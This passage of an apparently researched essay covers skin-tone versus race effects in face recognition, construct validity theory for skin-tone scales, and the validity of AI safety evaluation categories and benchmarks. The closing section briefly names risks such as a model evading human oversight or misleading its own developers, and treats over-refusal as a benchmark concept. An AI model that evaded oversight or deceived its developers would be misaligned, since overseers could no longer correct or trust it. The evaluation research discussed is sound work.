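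Face recognition software declares a match when the similarity score for two images is above a threshold. If all the scores for a group are higher, the group gets fewer false non-matches but more false matches. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* reports this pattern from earlier work by Krishnapriya and colleagues, in which pairs of African American faces scored higher than pairs of Caucasian faces whether or not they showed the same person. Which group has "lower accuracy" therefore depends on which type of error is counted.

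The two errors also harm people differently. A false non-match may delay a traveller at a border, while a false match may let a stranger unlock a phone or make an innocent person a suspect.

### Why software misses the same person

The best evidence that skin tone matters for false non-matches comes from the Maryland laboratory. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) tested 11 commercial camera systems on 363 people. When the systems compared two photographs of the same person, scores were lower for people with darker skin, and skin reflectance predicted the scores better than self-identified race did. The researchers measured reflectance from controlled photographs, a method that Howard and colleagues later found to agree well with a colorimeter. The effect of skin tone was almost negligible for the most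 accurate system, so dark skin doesn't make these errors inevitable.

Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and matching software and selected the best set of predictors for each. Skin lightness was in 61% of these sets. Race was in only 6%, and every set that included race also included lightness.

Lightness might have had an advantage because it is a continuous measurement, while race is a handful of categories. A comparison within one race avoids some of this problem. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports that scores varied with skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black or African American, but not among those who identified as White. That would make sense if many cameras exposed light and medium skin well but lost detail in dark skin. Face shape also varies within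 a racial group, so the comparison doesn't completely rule it out as a cause.

More recent evidence concerns an earlier step, detecting a face in the picture. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) tested two photo kiosks intended for travellers on 624 volunteers. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, and the other failed for 44. Skin lightness, measured with a colorimeter, explained the worse kiosk's failures better than race did. For people of average age without glasses or a head covering, that kiosk's estimated failure rate was 8.0% for the darkest skin and 0.45% for the lightest.

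The researchers then ran three free face detectors on the better kiosk's pictures. The estimated failure rate of an old detector from the OpenCV software library, which the worse kiosk also used, ranged from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.3% for the darkest. A newer neural network found every face in the same pictures. The old detector missed only 0.3% of faces in carefully controlled photographs of the volunteers. The failures therefore depended on the combination of dark skin, ordinary photographs and outdated software.

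These studies all come from one laboratory and used similar methods, and results from mugshots differ from theirs. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, US government tests in 2019 found more false non-matches for Caucasians in mugshot-quality images, but more for African Americans in lower-quality images. The order wouldn't reverse if dark skin always lowered the match scores between images of the same person.

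Exposure could explain at least part of the reversal. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) studied mugshots in which Caucasian women had lower same-person similarity scores than African American women. Many of the Caucasian women's photographs were overexposed. Among those whose skin pixels clustered around a single brightness, 40% had nearly white pixels on at least a quarter of the skin.

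Pangelinan and colleagues then selected pairs of photographs so that the difference in brightness within a pair was similar for both groups. This cut the distance between the groups' scores by up to 46.8%. Selecting pairs by the pattern of brightness across the face cut it by up to 57.6%. Both figures are the best results from several selections. Photographs with nearly identical brightness may also be similar in other ways, such as being taken closer together in time. Even so, the results suggest that poor exposure can disadvantage people with either light or dark skin.

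A gap also appears on poor images in Brazil. *UFPR-PEs* (2026) tests whether software can find a person in a gallery of known faces, and groups people by self-declared race or colour. On easy and medium images, the software was almost perfect for every group. On hard images, it did best for white people and had very similar results for black people and "parda" people, a Brazilian category for people of mixed or brown appearance. If skin lightness alone were responsible, the parda group would probably fall between the other two, but the benchmark has no skin measurements to check this.

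### Why software confuses strangers

False matches may be a larger source of disparity than missed matches. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that demographic groups differed much more in false positives, which include false matches, than in false negatives. The evidence that skin tone causes these differences is weaker than the evidence that they exist.

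*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes two experiments in which Krishnapriya and colleagues used only African American men, to hold race and gender constant. They took pairs of mugshots of different men. Some pairs had similarity scores high enough to be false matches at a threshold that wrongly accepts one pair in 10,000. Others had scores in the middle of the range, too low to be false matches. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have shown more men with dark skin than the mid-range pairs did.

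Three people rated each photograph from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The mix of ratings was nearly the same in both sets of pairs, and V was the most common rating in each.

The ratings were noisy, with all three raters agreeing on only 36% of the photographs from the middle range and 31% of those from the high-scoring pairs. Random errors would shrink a real difference, as they do in an audit, but are unlikely to hide a very large one. Krishnapriya and colleagues also got the same result when they corrected the colours, used six raters and added an ITA program. Almost none of the men were rated I or II, so the experiments can't show whether very light skin offers protection.

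High-scoring pairs more often showed two men with the same skin-tone rating. The software may therefore use skin tone as one sign that two faces are alike, without dark skin itself being a disadvantage. Other shared features could work in the same way. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) notes that members of a demographic group share some of the relative positions of points on the face. In tests of five leading algorithms, described by Biometric Update, pairs of people of the same race or gender scored higher.

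Recent systems still show differences between groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) used computer-generated faces in simulated video. With one system, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had 2 to 2.5 times the average false match rate. These two groups typically differ in skin tone, so an audit that sorted faces only from light to dark might not have identified both.

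Image quality may also contribute to false matches, as the results on underexposed and overexposed pairs show. But *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) found that differences in image quality between photographs of African Americans and Caucasians did not explain the difference in their scores.

The Maryland studies and the experiments on African American men are therefore compatible. Dark skin can lower the similarity score for two photographs of the same person if a camera records it badly, while shared facial features raise the score for photographs of different people. The evidence supports skin tone as a cause of failed detection and false non-matches in some camera systems, but false matches seem to depend more on other features that vary with ancestry.

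### Lightening the face in a photograph

Another study often cited in this dispute, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018), tested gender classification, as *Gender Shades* did. The researchers assembled portraits of politicians from the same six countries. IBM's classifier was right for 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women. The researchers then digitally lightened the darker-skinned women's skin and ran the classifier again.

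Muthukumar and colleagues lightened and darkened women's faces with two methods, one that shifted the brightness of the whole image and one that gave more realistic results. Of 212 darker-skinned women, 5 were classified correctly only after lightening with the first method, and 9 only after lightening with the second. Darkening the faces of 296 lighter-skinned women caused at most 2 new errors. The researchers concluded that skin type alone has a minimal effect.

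That conclusion is somewhat too strong. At 82.5% accuracy, the classifier had misclassified only about 37 of the 212 women, so the more realistic method corrected nearly a quarter of the errors. Most errors remained, however, which is still good evidence that something else mattered more. Most of the misclassified women had short hair, but accuracy was still lowest for darker-skinned women when the researchers used other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. The researchers suggest that the structure of the lips, eyes and cheeks, along with make-up, may be responsible.

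The experiment changed the colour in a finished photograph, so it tested whether the classifier responds to skin colour. It didn't test whether cameras record dark skin badly, because brightening an underexposed face can't restore detail the camera never captured. The official portraits were also well lit, which makes this loss of detail less likely.

Gender classification results also don't transfer directly to face recognition, because photographs in which software gets a person's gender wrong can produce more of one kind of recognition error and fewer of another. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) examined such errors in mugshots. Pairs of different people were less likely to produce a false match if the software had got one person's gender wrong and the other's right. But people whose gender it got right in some photographs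 and wrong in others had more false non-matches.

### Race labels are also a category scheme

Someone has to choose and assign race labels too, although they are treated as fixed in the dispute over skin tone and race. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) examined four face datasets that fairness researchers use, all with Black, White, East Asian and South Asian categories or near equivalents. For each dataset, they trained a classifier to reproduce its labels and then tested it on the other three.

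| Collection used for training | Accuracy on its own labels | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |

The drop suggests that the collections apply the same category names differently, although their photographs also differ. To test whether too little training data caused the drop, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. With one exception, classifiers from the same collection agreed with one another more than classifiers from different collections did, despite being trained on far fewer images. The differences were modest. On FairFace's photographs, for instance, the average kappa was 0.60 within collections and 0.55 between them.

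The classifiers agreed most about the Black category (0.78) and least about the White category (0.62). Agreement also varied widely among ethnic groups, from 0.96 for Korean faces and 0.89 for Gambian faces to 0.58 for Ethiopian, 0.47 for Filipino and 0.35 for Balochi faces (from a region that includes parts of Pakistan and Iran). Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Khan and Fu suggest that the collections contain a narrow, stereotyped selection of Black faces, which would make the category look more consistent than it is.

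Errors in race labels affect the measured gap in the same way as errors in skin-tone labels. The same model may show a smaller gap on a dataset whose race labels are less consistent. An Ethiopian person labelled Black in one dataset and South Asian in another would also count towards different groups in the two audits.

Simple race labels can be very reliable. For *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025), a study of sports players and referees, two people and a classifier sorted faces into Black and non-Black, with agreement (kappa) between 0.89 and 0.95. Skin lightness in the pictures could not have replaced these labels, because the ranges overlapped, with L* from 21 to 70 for Black players and from 42 to 77 for the others. But a reliable label doesn't identify the cause of an error, because "Black" and "non-Black" faces can differ in skin tone, face shape, hairstyle and the way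 photographers light them.

To separate these causes, an auditor must measure more than one trait well in the same people. Howard and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance whether to analyse race or lightness, or else to be cautious when interpreting the factors that a regression selects. An auditor can also compare people of different skin tones within one racial group, and people of different races with the same colorimeter reading. Photographing each person at several exposures, as Busch and colleagues do, would show how much of a gap disappears when the camera records everyone's face equally well.

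## What construct validity theory says about skin-tone scales

An auditor who checks annotators' skin-tone labels against a colorimeter assumes that the colorimeter measures the right thing. That is reasonable if the audit is about pigment, but the annotators' labels may be the better measure if it is about how employers treat people who look dark to them. Psychologists have argued over this kind of problem since the 1950s because they study constructs, such as anxiety and intelligence, that no device can measure directly. Their theory of construct validity is about how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of a particular construct.

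### Constructs and expected results

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests for which every available standard of comparison is doubtful. For instance, a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's "compulsive rigidity" may be no more accurate than the test it is used to check. A new spelling test is easier to check, because researchers can compare it with dictation.

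Cronbach and Meehl proposed writing down how the construct should relate to things people can observe, and then checking whether those relations hold. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, high scorers should sweat more than low scorers after hearing that they have failed an exam, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis should score higher than other people. Cronbach and Meehl called the full set of expected relations a nomological network. A confirmed prediction supports both the test and the theory. If a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the test, the other measure in the comparison or the theory.

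Their example of temperature shows how a measure can become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People originally judged heat by touch, and they trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. But thermometers gave more regular results than touch. For instance, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later explained why heat makes mercury expand, and by then, when touch and a thermometer disagreed, people concluded that touch was wrong.

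An auditor can write down a small network of predictions about skin tone. If a scale measures the pigment in someone's skin, its result should be darker on a sun-exposed forearm than on the inner upper arm, and it shouldn't change when the lighting dims. If the scale measures the colour of skin in a photograph, dimmer lighting should usually change the result. A change under dimmer lighting therefore supports the second interpretation and undermines the first, so an auditor has to name the construct before judging whether the scale is valid.

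A measure can also be suspect because it matches group membership too closely. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a test of attitudes towards the church, but Cronbach and Meehl expected the two groups' scores to overlap and would have doubted a test that separated the groups too well. Similarly, a skin-tone label that perfectly separated Black people from White people would be doubtful, because the measured skin colours of the two groups overlap.

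Ideally, researchers would calculate the share of the variation in scores that comes from the construct. Cronbach and Meehl thought this would rarely be possible. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists have followed their advice to quantify validity at all. Computer-generated skin makes the calculation easier because the program sets the amount of pigment. In the experiment with generated lesion images, melanin explained half of the variation in the ITA of the skin around the lesion.

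### Agreement between different methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished reliability from validity by how much the measurement methods differ. Three colorimeter readings of the same spot are taken by nearly identical methods, so their agreement shows reliability. If a colorimeter reading agrees with the judgment of a person holding a card of swatches, that is convergent evidence of validity, because the two methods are very different.

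Campbell and Fiske also wanted discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure doesn't agree too closely with measures of something else. They reanalysed data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. Children who liked a classmate may have rated that classmate highly on everything. Variation that comes from the measurement method rather than the trait is called method variance.

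One minimum requirement for construct validity is that two measures of the same thing, made by different methods, should correlate more strongly than measures of different things made by different methods. Ordinary photographs failed this requirement at the Maryland laboratory. Lightness in those photographs correlated less strongly with the colorimeter readings than self-reported race did, even though race is a different construct and was recorded in a different way. Carefully controlled photographs met the requirement, which was demanding here because race and lightness were closely related among the volunteers.

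Readings from two devices can correlate highly and still differ widely in value, as they did in the Canadian experiment. An auditor who sorts people with a fixed threshold needs readings that agree in value as well as in order.

### Does validity belong to a test or to its use?

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he wrote that the meaning people give to the scores and the actions they base on them have to be valid. According to *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), the US professional standards for testing similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. On this view, the validity of the Monk scale can be judged only for a specific interpretation, such as that a Monk label from a photograph shows how much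 melanin someone has.

Messick described two ways a measure can go wrong, and a skin-tone scale can have both faults at once. It can leave out part of the construct, as ITA leaves out redness if the construct is skin colour. It can also be affected by something outside the construct, as when people choose a lighter swatch because the background is white.

He also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but a harmful consequence counts against a measure only if it results from one of those two faults. Suppose an accurate audit finds that a hospital's lesion software misses cancers on dark skin, and the hospital stops using it for dark-skinned patients, who then wait longer for a diagnosis. The harm comes from the hospital's policy. If the audit missed the failure because dark-skinned patients were placed in the light group when their photographs were overexposed,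 the harm would come from the measurement. Before his 1989 account, Messick (1979) drew the line slightly differently in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, saying that science can judge whether a test measures what people take it to measure, but that whether to use it is an ethical question.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected much of this in favour of a simpler definition. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They wanted researchers to study how the attribute produces a score and to spend less effort correlating scores with other things.

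For Borsboom and colleagues, a score measures an attribute only if the attribute causally affects the score. A colorimeter does well by this standard as a measure of melanin. Melanin absorbs light, so skin with more of it reflects less light back to the sensor, and L*, the lightness reading, falls. Fitzpatrick types that annotators assign from photographs do badly as a measure of sun sensitivity, because the annotators see how dark the skin looks, and a person's tendency to burn has no separate effect on the picture. The labels may still correlate with burning, because melanin affects both. Someone who relies on networks of correlations could treat that as partial support for the labels' validity, but under the causal standard a correlation alone is not enough.

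Their definition also requires the attribute to exist, which is a problem for "skin tone" because no single attribute accounts for how someone's skin burns, what a colorimeter reads, how the skin looks in a photograph and what a stranger perceives. Melanin influences all four, but each also depends on other things.

But the causal definition is too weak to be an auditor's only test, because melanin causes some of the variation in ITA even across badly lit photographs. An auditor also needs to know how much of the variation has other causes and whether the remaining error matters for the decision being made, and Messick's approach covers both questions.

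### From a concept to a number

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this theory to the study of fairness in computing. They argue that many harms come from a mismatch between a construct and what a system measures. One of their examples is software that US health-care providers used to pick the patients with the greatest needs for extra care. The software predicted patients' future costs instead of their needs. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients the software picked were Black.

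Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Three of them, convergent, discriminant and consequential validity, come from the work above. Of the other four, content validity is whether a measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else, and face validity is whether its results look plausible. Predictive validity is whether the results predict related things that the measure doesn't include, and hypothesis validity is whether they support what researchers already believe about the construct. A measure can have each of the seven to a greater or lesser degree.

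They also warn about comparing a measure with others that nobody has validated. Reoffending risk scores that use arrests as a proxy for crimes will agree with one another, but all of them will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Agreement between skin-tone labels can mislead in the same way. Crowd workers and dermatologists who assign Fitzpatrick types from the same photographs may agree because both are judging colour.

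A better check compares the crowd's labels with patients' answers about burning and tanning. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, 1,327 people assigned skin types to close-up images of lesions, and the majority label matched the questionnaire-based type for 55.8% of the images. Agreement was highest for types VI (79.6%) and I (74.2%) and lowest for type IV (36.1%). Colour therefore predicts sun sensitivity fairly well at the extremes but poorly in the middle. The workers had practised with feedback, and only the more accurate workers' labels counted, so untrained annotators might do worse.

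Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, split measurement into four levels. They wrote mainly about generative AI but note that the framework suits other machine learning too. Here is how it might look for the invented hospital that is testing lesion software:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "skin tone" |
| Systematised concept | The amount of melanin in the healthy skin beside the lesion |
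| Instrument | Three colorimeter readings beside the lesion, averaged and converted to ITA |
| Measurements | −18° for one patient, 35° for another |

The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the broad idea to something observable. Writing it down lets people debate what to measure separately from how to measure it. Patients who know nothing about colorimeters can still object that the hospital has chosen the wrong concept, and Wallach and colleagues consider this one of the framework's main benefits. They complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument, as a skin-tone audit does if it names a scale but never defines skin tone.

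Several disputes about skin-tone scales become clearer when questions about the concept are separated from questions about the instrument that measures it. The choice between arctan and arctan2 for calculating ITA concerns the instrument, and arctan gives the wrong result for light skin with a bluish tint. Whether "dark" should begin at an ITA of 10° or −30° is partly a question about the concept, so careful measurement alone can't settle it. The choice between the Fitzpatrick questionnaire and the Monk scale is also mostly about the concept, since Fitzpatrick concerns how skin burns and Monk concerns how it looks.

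### Four constructs under one name

Sun sensitivity matters for an app that tells people how long they can stay in the sun, or for software that sets doses of ultraviolet light. An auditor of either would want to know whether it works for people who burn easily. Of the common instruments, only the Fitzpatrick questionnaire asks about burning, which gives it good content validity for this purpose, but it depends on people's memories. A stricter check would be to expose small patches of skin to increasing doses of ultraviolet light and record the dose at which each person's skin reddens.

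Pigment matters when a device sends light into the body, as a pulse oximeter does. A colorimeter is the best-supported way to measure pigment, provided that the auditor measures a relevant part of the body. In the lesion study, three consecutive readings had an intraclass correlation of 0.98 for ITA. The readings still don't match pigment perfectly, because blood and carotene also affect skin colour.

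The colour of skin in an image matters when the auditor suspects that a model fails on pictures in which skin looks dark. Barrett and colleagues describe how some students with dark complexions, taking exams from home during the pandemic, had to shine extra light on their faces because the monitoring software didn't detect them. The light changed the colour of their skin in the image but not their pigment. Pixel values measure colour in the image directly, so the main difficulty is choosing the right pixels and combining them sensibly.

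When a model learns from human decisions, such as who got hired, it matters how other people perceive and treat someone. Labels from human observers are the natural way to measure this, and the Monk scale suits them because annotators can use it fairly consistently. But consistency alone doesn't mean the labels predict how an employer would treat the person in the picture.

### The evidence for four instruments

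The table shows how well each instrument measures skin colour. Kappa and the intraclass correlation both equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Evidence | Fitzpatrick type | Monk tone | Colorimeter ITA | Image ITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Kappa of 0.76 between patients and investigators in Rotterdam | Kappa of 0.91 in Rotterdam, and 0.75 between two raters in the lesion study | Intraclass correlation of 0.98 for repeated readings, but two devices differed by 36° | Poor across cameras: lightness varied by about 38 units for the same face |
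| Content | Burning and tanning, not colour | Light to dark in ten uneven steps | Lightness and yellowness, not redness | The same as a colorimeter, plus lighting and camera |
| Convergent | Weaker correlation with ITA than Monk labels | Median ITA falls steadily from tone 1 to tone 10 | Two devices correlated at 0.91 | Intraclass correlation of 0.00 to 0.19 with a colorimeter |
| Discriminant | Weak link with lightness among people of the same race | White faces rated about two tones lighter than Black faces with the same measured lightness | Shuts out room light and the rater's view of race | Lighting explained about a fifth of the variation in generated images |
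| Consequential | Counted 26% of one group as dark, against 14% by ITA | People find it more inclusive than Fitzpatrick | Rules out old photographs of people nobody can measure | Can reverse an audit's conclusion about the same classifier |

The colorimeter has the strongest evidence overall, but its advantage is smaller when measurements come from different devices than when they come from one. The consequential row has the least evidence, and most of its entries describe effects on audits, not later effects on patients or travellers.

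Some of the evidence against the Fitzpatrick scale is weaker than it looks. Weir and colleagues plotted the measured colour of 501 patches of skin and tested how well each scale's categories separated them. They used the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within categories with the distance between them, so lower is better. The index was 2.70 for the Monk scale, 7.59 for Pantone swatches and 10.59 for Fitzpatrick types. But each patient had one Fitzpatrick type for the whole body, so anyone with a pale abdomen and tanned forearms increased the spread within a Fitzpatrick category. When the researchers compared patches from one part of the body at a time, Fitzpatrick types still scored worst at most sites on this index, though Pantone swatches scored worst on a second index, which showed no clear groups for any of the three scales.

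A scale that records more about skin tone can be less reliable. Pantone's 138 swatches record undertone as well as lightness, but two raters assessing the same skin reached a kappa of only 0.37 for undertone and 0.45 for lightness. The Monk scale records less, and its raters agreed much more.

The Monk labels also shifted when one rater labelled the same patients in person and, weeks later, from whole-body photographs. Compared with the in-person labels, the photograph labels were 0.70 tones lighter under white light and 0.15 tones darker under polarised light, which removes glare. Evidence that supports using a scale in person therefore doesn't automatically apply to photographs.

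The table's entries would be different for another construct. If the construct were sun sensitivity, the content described in the first column would be a strength. If it were the colour of skin in an image, the poor agreement between image ITA and a colorimeter wouldn't be a fault, because the two would be measuring different things.

### Is the best scale the one that finds the largest gap?

Weir and colleagues want skin-tone labels to have construct validity, work in different settings, and be able to detect differences in AI performance. They suggest that the Monk scale may be better than Fitzpatrick types at detecting these differences. The bruise-detection study makes a similar argument about finer scales.

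It is circular to choose a scale because it shows the most disparity. The purpose of an audit is to find out whether a disparity exists and how large it is, and an auditor who chooses a scale this way is using the result to select the evidence for it.

An auditor who judges scales by the size of the measured gap could also prefer bad labels to perfect ones, because labels that put underexposed pictures of light-skinned people in the dark group can double that gap.

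Trying several skin-tone scales and reporting only the largest gap makes it easier to mistake chance for bias. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of people whatever their skin tone, and an auditor compares two groups of 500. Chance alone would produce an average accuracy gap of 1.5 percentage points. If the auditor tried six unrelated two-group scales and reported the largest gap, the average would be about 3.1 points. Real skin-tone scales overlap, so the increase would be smaller.

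The best defence of the rule is that an insensitive scale can hide harm. Averaging over a wide group can mask a failure that affects only some of its members, and random labelling errors shrink a real gap, so a more accurate scale usually shows a larger gap when the disparity is real. Missing a cancer may also be much worse than investigating a false alarm. These are good reasons to look more closely at a scale that shows a large gap, but they don't show that the scale is more accurate, since the gap might come from noise.

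The argument is no longer circular when researchers know about the difference from another source. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the psychologist Stanley Porteus defended his maze test. Patients did worse on the maze after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and Porteus concluded that the maze was the better measure of planning. His reasoning wasn't circular because he knew about the surgery independently of the tests, but he still had to assume that the surgery had damaged the patients' ability to plan.

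### Planting a known gap

Researchers can compare skin-tone scales by creating a known gap in a model's accuracy and testing how closely the estimate from each scale matches it. They would use photographs of people whose skin they have measured with a colorimeter, and alter the model's results by a fixed rule. For example, they could switch randomly chosen answers between right and wrong until the model is right for 90% of light-skinned people and 80% of dark-skinned people. Annotators and programs would label the photographs without seeing the colorimeter readings or the model's results. The best scale would be the one whose estimate came closest to 10 percentage points, not the one with the highest estimate.

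The researchers should also run a test with no planted gap, to see which scales still show one. When scales have different numbers of groups, the summary measure needs to correct for chance, or the scales with more groups will have an unfair advantage.

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 light-skinned and 1,000 dark-skinned people, 200 photographs in each group are underexposed. Annotators using swatches mislabel a random 10% of each group. A program that assigns labels from pixel values labels every underexposed light-skinned person as dark and makes no other mistakes. The figures exclude random variation.

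| What the researchers plant | True gap by measured skin | Gap from swatch labels | Gap from pixel labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy on light skin, 80% on dark skin | 10 points | 8.0 points | 8.3 points |
| 90% accuracy for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% on well-exposed photographs and 60% on underexposed ones, for both groups | 0 | 0 | 11.7 points |

The gap measured with pixel labels is never smaller than the gap measured with swatch labels, so an auditor who chose whichever labels gave the largest gap would choose pixel labels. In the first row, the pixel-label gap is also slightly closer to the true gap. In the last row, pixel labels produce a large gap between two groups of people whom the model treats identically.

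Yet if the construct is colour in the image, the pixel labels are right in the last row, because the model does perform worse on pictures in which skin looks dark. The planted rule has to match the construct the audit is about. A gap based on colorimeter readings will also favour scales that follow the colorimeter, so a fair comparison would include gaps that depend on hue or perceived tone.

Howard and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a simulation of face recognition. They built in an effect of skin lightness, then checked which lightness data revealed it.

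Switching answers at random is artificial, since real models fail more often on blurred or unusual pictures. Researchers could instead retrain a model after removing most of the images of dark-skinned people from its training data. The errors would be more natural, but the researchers wouldn't know the exact size of the gap in advance and would need a large separate test to estimate it.

### When perception matters more than pigment

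Discrimination may depend on how people perceive skin tone, as when an employer rejects an applicant for looking dark. Barrett and colleagues point out that skin tone has social meaning that colour values don't capture, and that Ellis Monk has traced attitudes towards lighter and darker people in the United States back to slavery in his research. If a hiring model learned from decisions like that employer's, an audit based on colorimeter readings might miss part of the harm, because a colorimeter doesn't measure how people perceive skin tone.

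Raters tend to judge White faces as lighter than Black faces with the same measured skin tone. In an audit of how people are treated, even this tendency may be part of the construct, because employers could make the same judgement.

Without limits, that defence would excuse any mistake an annotator makes. The annotators' perception is useful only if it resembles that of the people whose decisions are at issue. Labels from one country may poorly reflect how employers in another perceive skin tone, and an auditor can learn nothing about discrimination from a tired annotator's mistake.

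Jacobs and Wallach prefer people to report their own race and gender, and they warn that inferring such traits from other data can do harm even when researchers do it carefully. But a stranger who discriminates against people acts on how they look to him, which a self-report doesn't record. Patients in San Francisco and the annotators who labelled their photographs often chose different skin tones for the same patient. An auditor who studies discrimination may therefore need both self-reported labels and annotators' labels, with the consent of the people in the pictures.

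A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger, so its readings don't depend directly on how dark the skin looks to anyone. Face recognition can be affected by both the skin's physical properties and how people perceive it. A camera can lose detail in dark skin for purely physical reasons, while people decide whose photographs to collect and how to light them.

Researchers can test whether perceived tone adds anything to a colorimeter reading. They could take a set of real decisions, such as who gets a job interview or a loan, and record each applicant's perceived tone and colorimeter reading. If perceived tone still predicts the decisions among applicants with the same reading and similar qualifications, an audit of a model that learned from those decisions should include it. The researchers would also have to record perceived race, since perceived tone might predict the decisions only because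 it partly reflects perceived race.

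## Whether the categories in AI safety evaluations measure what they name

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or tends to do it. Its results depend on an evaluation taxonomy, the list of harms, risks or behaviours that evaluators use to sort their tests. Like skin tone, "deception" and "loss of control" are constructs, so a test named after one of them may measure something else.

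### How a list of risks shapes a test

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers whose models could cause harm on a very large scale. A Code of Practice turns those duties into specific commitments. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Code's taxonomy, which has four main risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm. The taxonomy also lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that could contribute to these risks. Capabilities are things a model can do, such as writing software exploits or evading human oversight, and propensities are things it tends to do, such as hallucinating (presenting false information as fact).

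Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the same four risks. It puts CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation under misuse and treats loss of control separately. Classifying manipulation as misuse can affect which tests evaluators think of. They will probably test whether a person could use the model to manipulate someone else. A model that misleads its own developers fits better under loss of control, even if it relies on the same skill.

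Categories also affect how evaluators judge answers. Prandi and colleagues' mapping counts most questions in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, as tests of hallucination. A model may get one wrong because it doesn't know the answer, and they acknowledge that the mapping confuses such ignorance with making things up. Scoring rules can also be too lenient. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

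Finally, the overall score depends on how evaluators combine the category scores. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of 1,800 privacy prompts and 20% of 200 deception prompts. Pooling all the prompts gives an unsafe rate of 3.8%, while averaging the two categories gives 11%. The pooled rate is lower only because the evaluators wrote nine times as many privacy prompts as deception prompts.

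### Tests that share a name

Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule, lack a clear account of what they measure. In 2025 Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that more than half of these either used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or did not define it, and that slightly under half gave neither an argument nor data to show that they measured it.

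When a benchmark's designers never checked that it measures the concept it is named for, its users have to trust that it does. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading, but the review doesn't establish that, because an unchecked benchmark can still measure its concept well.

Caban looked at a narrower kind of evidence, whether different judges give the same score to the same answer. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field.

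Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the top models scored too close to the median model and four because answer formatting had distorted the rankings. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

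The method adapts two checks from Campbell and Fiske. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank models similarly, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. Capability benchmarks passed the first check but largely failed the second, because reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with each other. Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks for the same concept had correlations near or below zero, so a model that looked good on one bias benchmark could look bad on another.

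Desai and colleagues also examined answers to individual questions. They hid a fifth of the results, then predicted them once with a single ability score per model for both benchmarks in a pair and once with a separate score for each benchmark. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate scores should hardly improve the predictions. They measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than an incorrect one.

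| Pairs of benchmarks | Average AUC gained from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

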